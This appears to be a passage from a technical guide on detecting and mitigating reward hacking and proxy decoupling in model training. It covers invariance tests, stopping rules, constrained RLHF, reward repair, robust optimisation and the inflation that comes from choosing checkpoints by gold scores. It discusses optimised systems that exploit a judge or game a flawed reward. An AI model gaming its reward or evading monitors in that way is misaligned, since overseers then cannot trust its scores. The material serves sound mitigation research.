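Analysts can partly test with data whether a relationship survives a change of policy. The standard tests follow Engle and Hendry (1990), *Testing Super Exogeneity and Invariance in Regression Models*. These tests separate a *marginal model*, which describes how the proxy gets its value, from a *conditional model*, which describes the target given the proxy.

A proxy is super-exogenous if it meets two conditions. Analysts must be able to estimate the conditional model without also modelling how the proxy gets its value, which is called weak exogeneity. The parameters of the conditional model must also stay the same when the marginal model changes, which is called invariance. Hendry and Santos (2007), in *Automatic Tests for Super Exogeneity*, developed a version of the test that a computer can run automatically:

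1. Fit a marginal model that predicts the proxy from its own past and other known influences.
2. Look for dates when this model fails. The program gives each observation an indicator, which equals 1 on that date and 0 otherwise, and keeps the significant ones. It has to try them in blocks, since there are as many indicators as observations.
3. Add the surviving indicators to the conditional model.
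4. Test whether their coefficients there are all zero. If they are not, the relationship did not hold when the proxy's behaviour changed.

With 100 observations and a 1% significance level, about one indicator will survive the second step by chance.

A simpler version works when the team knows the date of the change. Suppose the team increases optimisation pressure halfway through 100 readings, and the average proxy score rises by 2. The old line has a slope of 0.8, so the target should rise by 1.6, but it rises by only 0.6. If the slope within each half is still 0.8, regressing the target on the proxy and an indicator for the second half gives the indicator a coefficient of −1.0. With a residual standard deviation of 0.6 and a proxy standard deviation of 1 within each half, the coefficient's standard error is 0.17, so the old relationship clearly no longer held after the pressure increased.

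Kia's *Interest-Free and Interest-Bearing Money Demand* examines the policy invariance and stability of money demand in Iran, using quarterly data from 1966 to 1998. Demand for interest-free money was stable, but demand for interest-bearing money was not. A team with several proxies should test each one separately, even when they all come from the same system.

The test has no power unless the way the proxy gets its value has changed, so a long history without such a change cannot show that a relationship will hold under a new policy. Hendry and Santos warn in *An automatic test of super exogeneity* that changes which leave averages the same are hard to detect. A fall in slope can leave averages the same, so the CUSUM of recursive residuals can miss it too.

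A rejection is ambiguous too. It can mean that the parameters changed with the policy, or that weak exogeneity never held, for instance because officials set the proxy in response to the same shocks that moved the target. An outside event on the same date as the policy change would also produce a rejection. Deregulation often came at about the same time as a change in monetary policy, so the test alone could not have settled the dispute about monetary targets.

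A software team can do something central banks could not: raise and lower the pressure on the proxy at randomly chosen dates. An outside event might coincide with one of these changes, but is unlikely to coincide with most. If the proxy's relationship to the goal weakens whenever the pressure rises, the pressure is probably the cause. The team still has to find out whether the pressure acts through the system or through people's behaviour.

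### From evidence to cause

The instrument check comes first because a changed instrument can distort the other results. Several causes can act together, as in the support assistant's 25-point fall, so each comparison should produce an estimate of how much its cause contributed.

| Pattern of evidence | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The current instrument scores frozen items differently | The measuring instrument | The system may have become worse as well |
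| Frozen items score the same, and a saved old system keeps the old relationship on today's inputs | The optimised system, including one that exploits an unchanged judge | Users who have learned to exploit only the new system |
| Frozen items score the same, the old system shows the break too, and so do groups that nobody judges on the proxy | The outside world | A response to the proxy that spread to the comparison groups |
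| Frozen items score the same and the old system shows the break too, but groups that nobody judges on the proxy do not | People's response to the proxy | Differences between the groups that existed beforehand |
| The break began before anyone used the proxy for decisions | The outside world | Earlier informal use of the proxy |
| The relationship weakens whenever the team raises the pressure at random dates | The optimised system or people's response | Chance, if there were only a few changes |
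| Every comparison gives the old result, and new gold labels fit the old line | A false alarm | A change too small for the sample to detect |

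## Acting on an alarm without spoiling the check

If a change in the measuring instrument probably caused the alarm, the team can correct the instrument and leave the optimised system alone. If the system is the likely cause, the team has several options, which it can combine.

| Response | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause optimisation | It is easy to reverse and gives time for an audit | Idle hardware and a later finish |
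| Return to an earlier checkpoint | It undoes harm that has already happened | Any real progress since that checkpoint |
| Limit further movement from the base policy | Optimisation continues where the proxy is still informative | Improvements that lie beyond the limit |
| Repair the proxy | It removes a known fault and keeps what the proxy gets right | New labels and more training |
| Replace the proxy | It suits a proxy with too many faults to repair | A new baseline, and faults that nobody has found yet |

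Returning to an earlier checkpoint is rarely enough, because training again with the same proxy and settings will probably cause the same problem. The team also has to change the proxy, limit optimisation in the next run (for example, with the χ² penalty described earlier), or choose a training recipe with a lower forecast risk of hacking.

Pausing training may not end the optimisation. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking points out that many deployed systems generate several answers and use a reward model to pick one, which further optimises for the same flawed score. A team that stops training because of a problem with its reward model should weaken that selection too.

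*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for limiting an agent's capabilities. Under its assumptions, however little information people convey about what they want, some proxy would improve on present outcomes if the agent's capabilities were limited enough. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' law, but the result does not give the right limit for the proxy a team already has.

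### The cost of a needless stop

Suppose a training run costs $10,000 a day, and the last checkpoint that experts found healthy is five days old. The monitor raises an alarm in 80% of the weeks when decoupling begins and in 5% of other weeks. If decoupling begins in 2% of weeks, the chance that an alarm is correct is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%.

The team could continue for another week, which wastes $70,000 if the alarm is real. It could return to the old checkpoint immediately, which wastes $50,000 of good training if the alarm is false. Or it could pause for a day while experts label a fresh sample, and return to the old checkpoint only if they confirm the problem. Suppose this audit detects 80% of real problems and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

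| Choice | Cost if the alarm is real | Cost if it is false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for a week | $70,000 | $0 | $17,200 |
| Return at once | $0 | $50,000 | $37,700 |
| Pause and audit | $24,000 | $12,500 | $15,300 |

Pausing is the cheapest choice here, and would be for any chance between about 21% and 61% that the alarm is real. If the monitor raised twice as many false alarms, that chance would be only 14%, and the team should continue. If a week of continuing cost $700,000 because users already relied on the model, returning at once would be cheapest, at $37,700 compared with $46,300 for a pause.

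These figures assume that the audit and the monitor make independent errors. If both depend on the same judge model, a confirming audit adds much less evidence.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a stopping rule that prevents any decline. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies in its occupancy measure. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest. The set of possible policies has flat boundaries because the frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with how the environment works.

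The proxy and the true reward differ by the angle between their directions. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° a step in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

Suppose the proxy rises fastest to the north and the true reward rises fastest 40° west of north. We scale both so that a step in the direction where each rises fastest raises it by 1. A step north then raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 40° = 0.77. Eventually the optimiser reaches a wall and can keep raising the proxy only by sliding along it, say 60° east of north. Each step now raises the proxy by cos 60° = 0.5 but changes the true reward by cos 100° = −0.17, so the true reward peaks when the optimiser reaches the wall.

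The true reward can still rise after the optimiser hits a wall. If the wall turned the optimiser only 30° to the east, the true reward would rise by cos 70° = 0.34 per step. But Karwowski and colleagues proved that an optimiser that always takes the steepest route gains less proxy reward per step after each wall. Each wall turns it further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

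Their rule uses this shrinking gain. The team chooses θ, the largest angle it considers possible between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × gain in the proxy's own direction

With θ = 40°, the threshold is 0.64. The team would stop at the first wall, where the gain falls to 0.5, but would continue past the second, where it is 0.87.

If the real angle is no larger than θ, no step before the stopping point can lower the true reward. Setting θ too high only makes the team stop too early, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule. Expert judgements can help estimate the angle, but a bound based on a sample has sampling error.

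To keep the guarantee, the team has to stop as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even if the actual true reward would keep rising. For example, if the true reward rose fastest 40° *east* of north, sliding along the first wall would raise it by cos 20° = 0.94 per step, and the team would miss all of that gain by stopping.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. The average loss of true reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

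| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early |
|---|---|
| Random decision problems | 10% |
| Trees | 20–21% |
| Open grids | 29–31% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% |
| Grids beside a cliff | 44% |

The median loss in the random problems was only about 0.1%, so most of the loss came from a minority of runs. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Even where the true reward fell without the rule, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early helped on average only if the fall exceeded about 21% of the possible range. The rule is therefore best suited to cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

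These conditions were favourable because the researchers had made both rewards and could compute the angle between them. For a large model, the team would have to estimate the occupancy measure from samples, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. Aouad and colleagues later cite the geometric explanation but study how much gold reward is achievable with an imperfect proxy.

### Holding several reward models at their limits

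A single stopping point works less well when a system is trained on several reward models, since each can stop tracking quality at a different time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold measurement averaged other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity and did not use human ratings.

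They first trained on each reward alone and recorded the score at which the gold measurement peaked. They call this score the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the gold measurement as a function of both scores. The surface did not peak at the pair of scores given by the two proxy points.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the gains in two scores, and suppose that

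quality = 6a + 6b − a² − b² − ab

The last term represents a fault that the scores share. For example, both might reward long replies, and raising both would add to the harm from length. If a rises alone, quality peaks at a = 3. But the scores are correlated, because longer replies also raise b. If b rises half as fast as a, the peak moves to a = 2.57. If the team can set both freely, quality peaks at 12, when a = b = 2. Setting both to 3 gives only 9, no better than raising a alone to 3.

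After finding the joint limits, Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model to stay as close as possible to the base policy while holding each score at its limit. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on a reward while its score is below the limit and lowers it while the score is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

This produced the best final results over five runs per method. A version that let scores exceed their limits did slightly worse, possibly because the intent score drifted past its limit. The joint limits also beat the separate ones. Limits 10% too low made quality level off early, and limits 10% too high let the scores rise past the point where they were useful. A 10% margin is narrow for a team with noisy gold measurements, and the evidence comes from one task with two rewards.

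*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with a single reward model. The weights adjusted too slowly and stayed high after the score had reached its limit, so the researchers had to change how the algorithm bounds them.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find the limits. They also tried adjusting the limits within one longer run, using the gold measurement to choose each new pair. This worked well and saved a lot of computation, but it made the gold measurement part of the optimiser, so a high final score on it was no longer independent evidence of quality.

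### Repairing the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to the proxy. People compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy. The team trains a neural network on their choices to produce the correction, trains a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeats the process.

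On the highway, people would prefer ordinary merging to a blocked ramp, but the proxy scores the blocked ramp higher. The network could fix this by raising the reward for merging or lowering the reward for blocking. The method favours lowering the reward for blocking, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy scores bad behaviour too highly. It also keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already matched people's choices.

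Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the highway, pandemic, diabetes and tomato tasks. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and its policies outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. After two rounds of corrections, it was well ahead on every task except the highway. Several alternatives improved and then got worse as comparisons accumulated, so a team without gold measurements could not tell which version to keep. However, the results average only three runs, and the researchers simulated people's choices from the true reward. Real people may make errors that the simulation lacks.

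The corrected reward is still a proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised it for longer, performance stayed steady or improved on the highway and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated on the diabetes task. A team should therefore restart its monitor after correcting the reward. It can score saved outputs of the base policy with the corrected proxy and fit a new line relating those scores to the outputs' existing gold labels.

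### Training for the worst case

If the team can't find the fault, it can train a policy that would do reasonably well whatever the fault turned out to be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that the true reward has a known correlation, r, with the proxy under the base policy. It then trains against the worst reward function that fits this assumption. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the guaranteed true gain is

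r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

For the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, this guarantees a gain of about 0.19 at r = 0.8, almost the same as the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues. At r = 0.99, it guarantees 1.46, compared with 1.40 from their bound. Training maximises this guaranteed gain instead of the proxy itself.

The table compares the resulting policies with those from the baseline, Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² method. The base policy scores zero, and the worst case excludes situations that the base policy never reached.

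| Environment | True reward, baseline | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, baseline | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The method optimises the worst case, so its large improvements there are unsurprising. The true reward fell in three of the five environments, by about a quarter on the highway. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, nearly eliminated this drop, scoring 16.5 on the highway. But the variant's advantage in the worst case shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

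The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, r. In the highway task, the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. Of those up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 led to a higher true reward than the base policy. They chose 0.3 by its worst-case score, which does not require the true reward, whereas tuning the baseline does.

### When the check becomes a target

Outside such experiments, a team has only gold measurements. Each time it uses them to choose a checkpoint or a setting, or to decide whether to launch, it selects for high gold scores as well as for quality.

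Suppose a run produces 100 checkpoints that each answer 70% of questions correctly. The team tests each checkpoint on a different set of 200 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard error of each score is 3.2 percentage points, and the highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors above 70%. The chosen checkpoint would therefore score about 78% on average in the test, but 70% on new questions.

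| Checkpoints compared | Winner's average score, 200 questions each | Winner's average score, 1,000 questions each | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 100 | 78% | 74% | 70% |

If every checkpoint answers the same 200 questions, the chance errors in their scores tend to go in the same direction, so the highest score is less inflated. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the highest of 100 would average about 76%.

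This inflation can hide a real decline. If every checkpoint's true score had fallen from 70% to 66%, the best of 100 would still score about 74%, and the team would see a four-point gain.

Auditor bias can be a problem as well as luck. If the auditors overrate confident answers, their scores on a second sample would seem to confirm the choice of a confident checkpoint.

A team can end up optimising against the alarm itself if it changes the settings and restarts after every alarm, then keeps the first run that finishes without one. If the proxy decouples from the goal in every run and the monitor misses 20% of such runs, the chance that one passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The team should therefore report the number of restarts with the final result.

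### Limited looks, fresh samples and a reserve

The team can limit the damage by deciding in advance how often it will use gold scores to make choices. Comparing 10 evenly spaced checkpoints instead of 100 cuts the inflation from 8 points to 5. With the same total number of labels, the team could then score each checkpoint on 2,000 questions, which would reduce the inflation to under 2 points. The team can also give the people tuning the system a pass or fail instead of an exact score, which leaves them less information to optimise against.

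As with launches chosen by A/B tests, the team should estimate a checkpoint's quality from a fresh sample of both questions and answers. E-processes also need fresh labels. Their guarantee holds if the team checks repeatedly as new labels arrive, but it fails if the team selects a checkpoint for its good labels and then feeds those labels to the monitor.

A fresh sample from the same source corrects for luck but not for the source's persistent errors, so the team also needs a reserve measurement from a different source. If a judge model provides the routine gold scores, the reserve could be a panel of experts with time to check facts. Nobody should see its results until the team has chosen what to launch. If the system fails the reserve check and the team revises it until it passes, the reserve has become another target and the team needs to replace it.

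The reserve also has to be large enough for its purpose. With 200 labels, its 95% margin of error is about 6 points, which is usually small enough to show that a claimed 78% is too high when the true figure is 70%. Detecting a fall from 70% to 66% with 80% power takes about 1,000 labels.

Experiments in 2026 found that measures never used in training can also lose accuracy while a model trains. The team should therefore test the reserve measure before relying on it, using recent outputs, including some known failures, whose quality experts have established independently.
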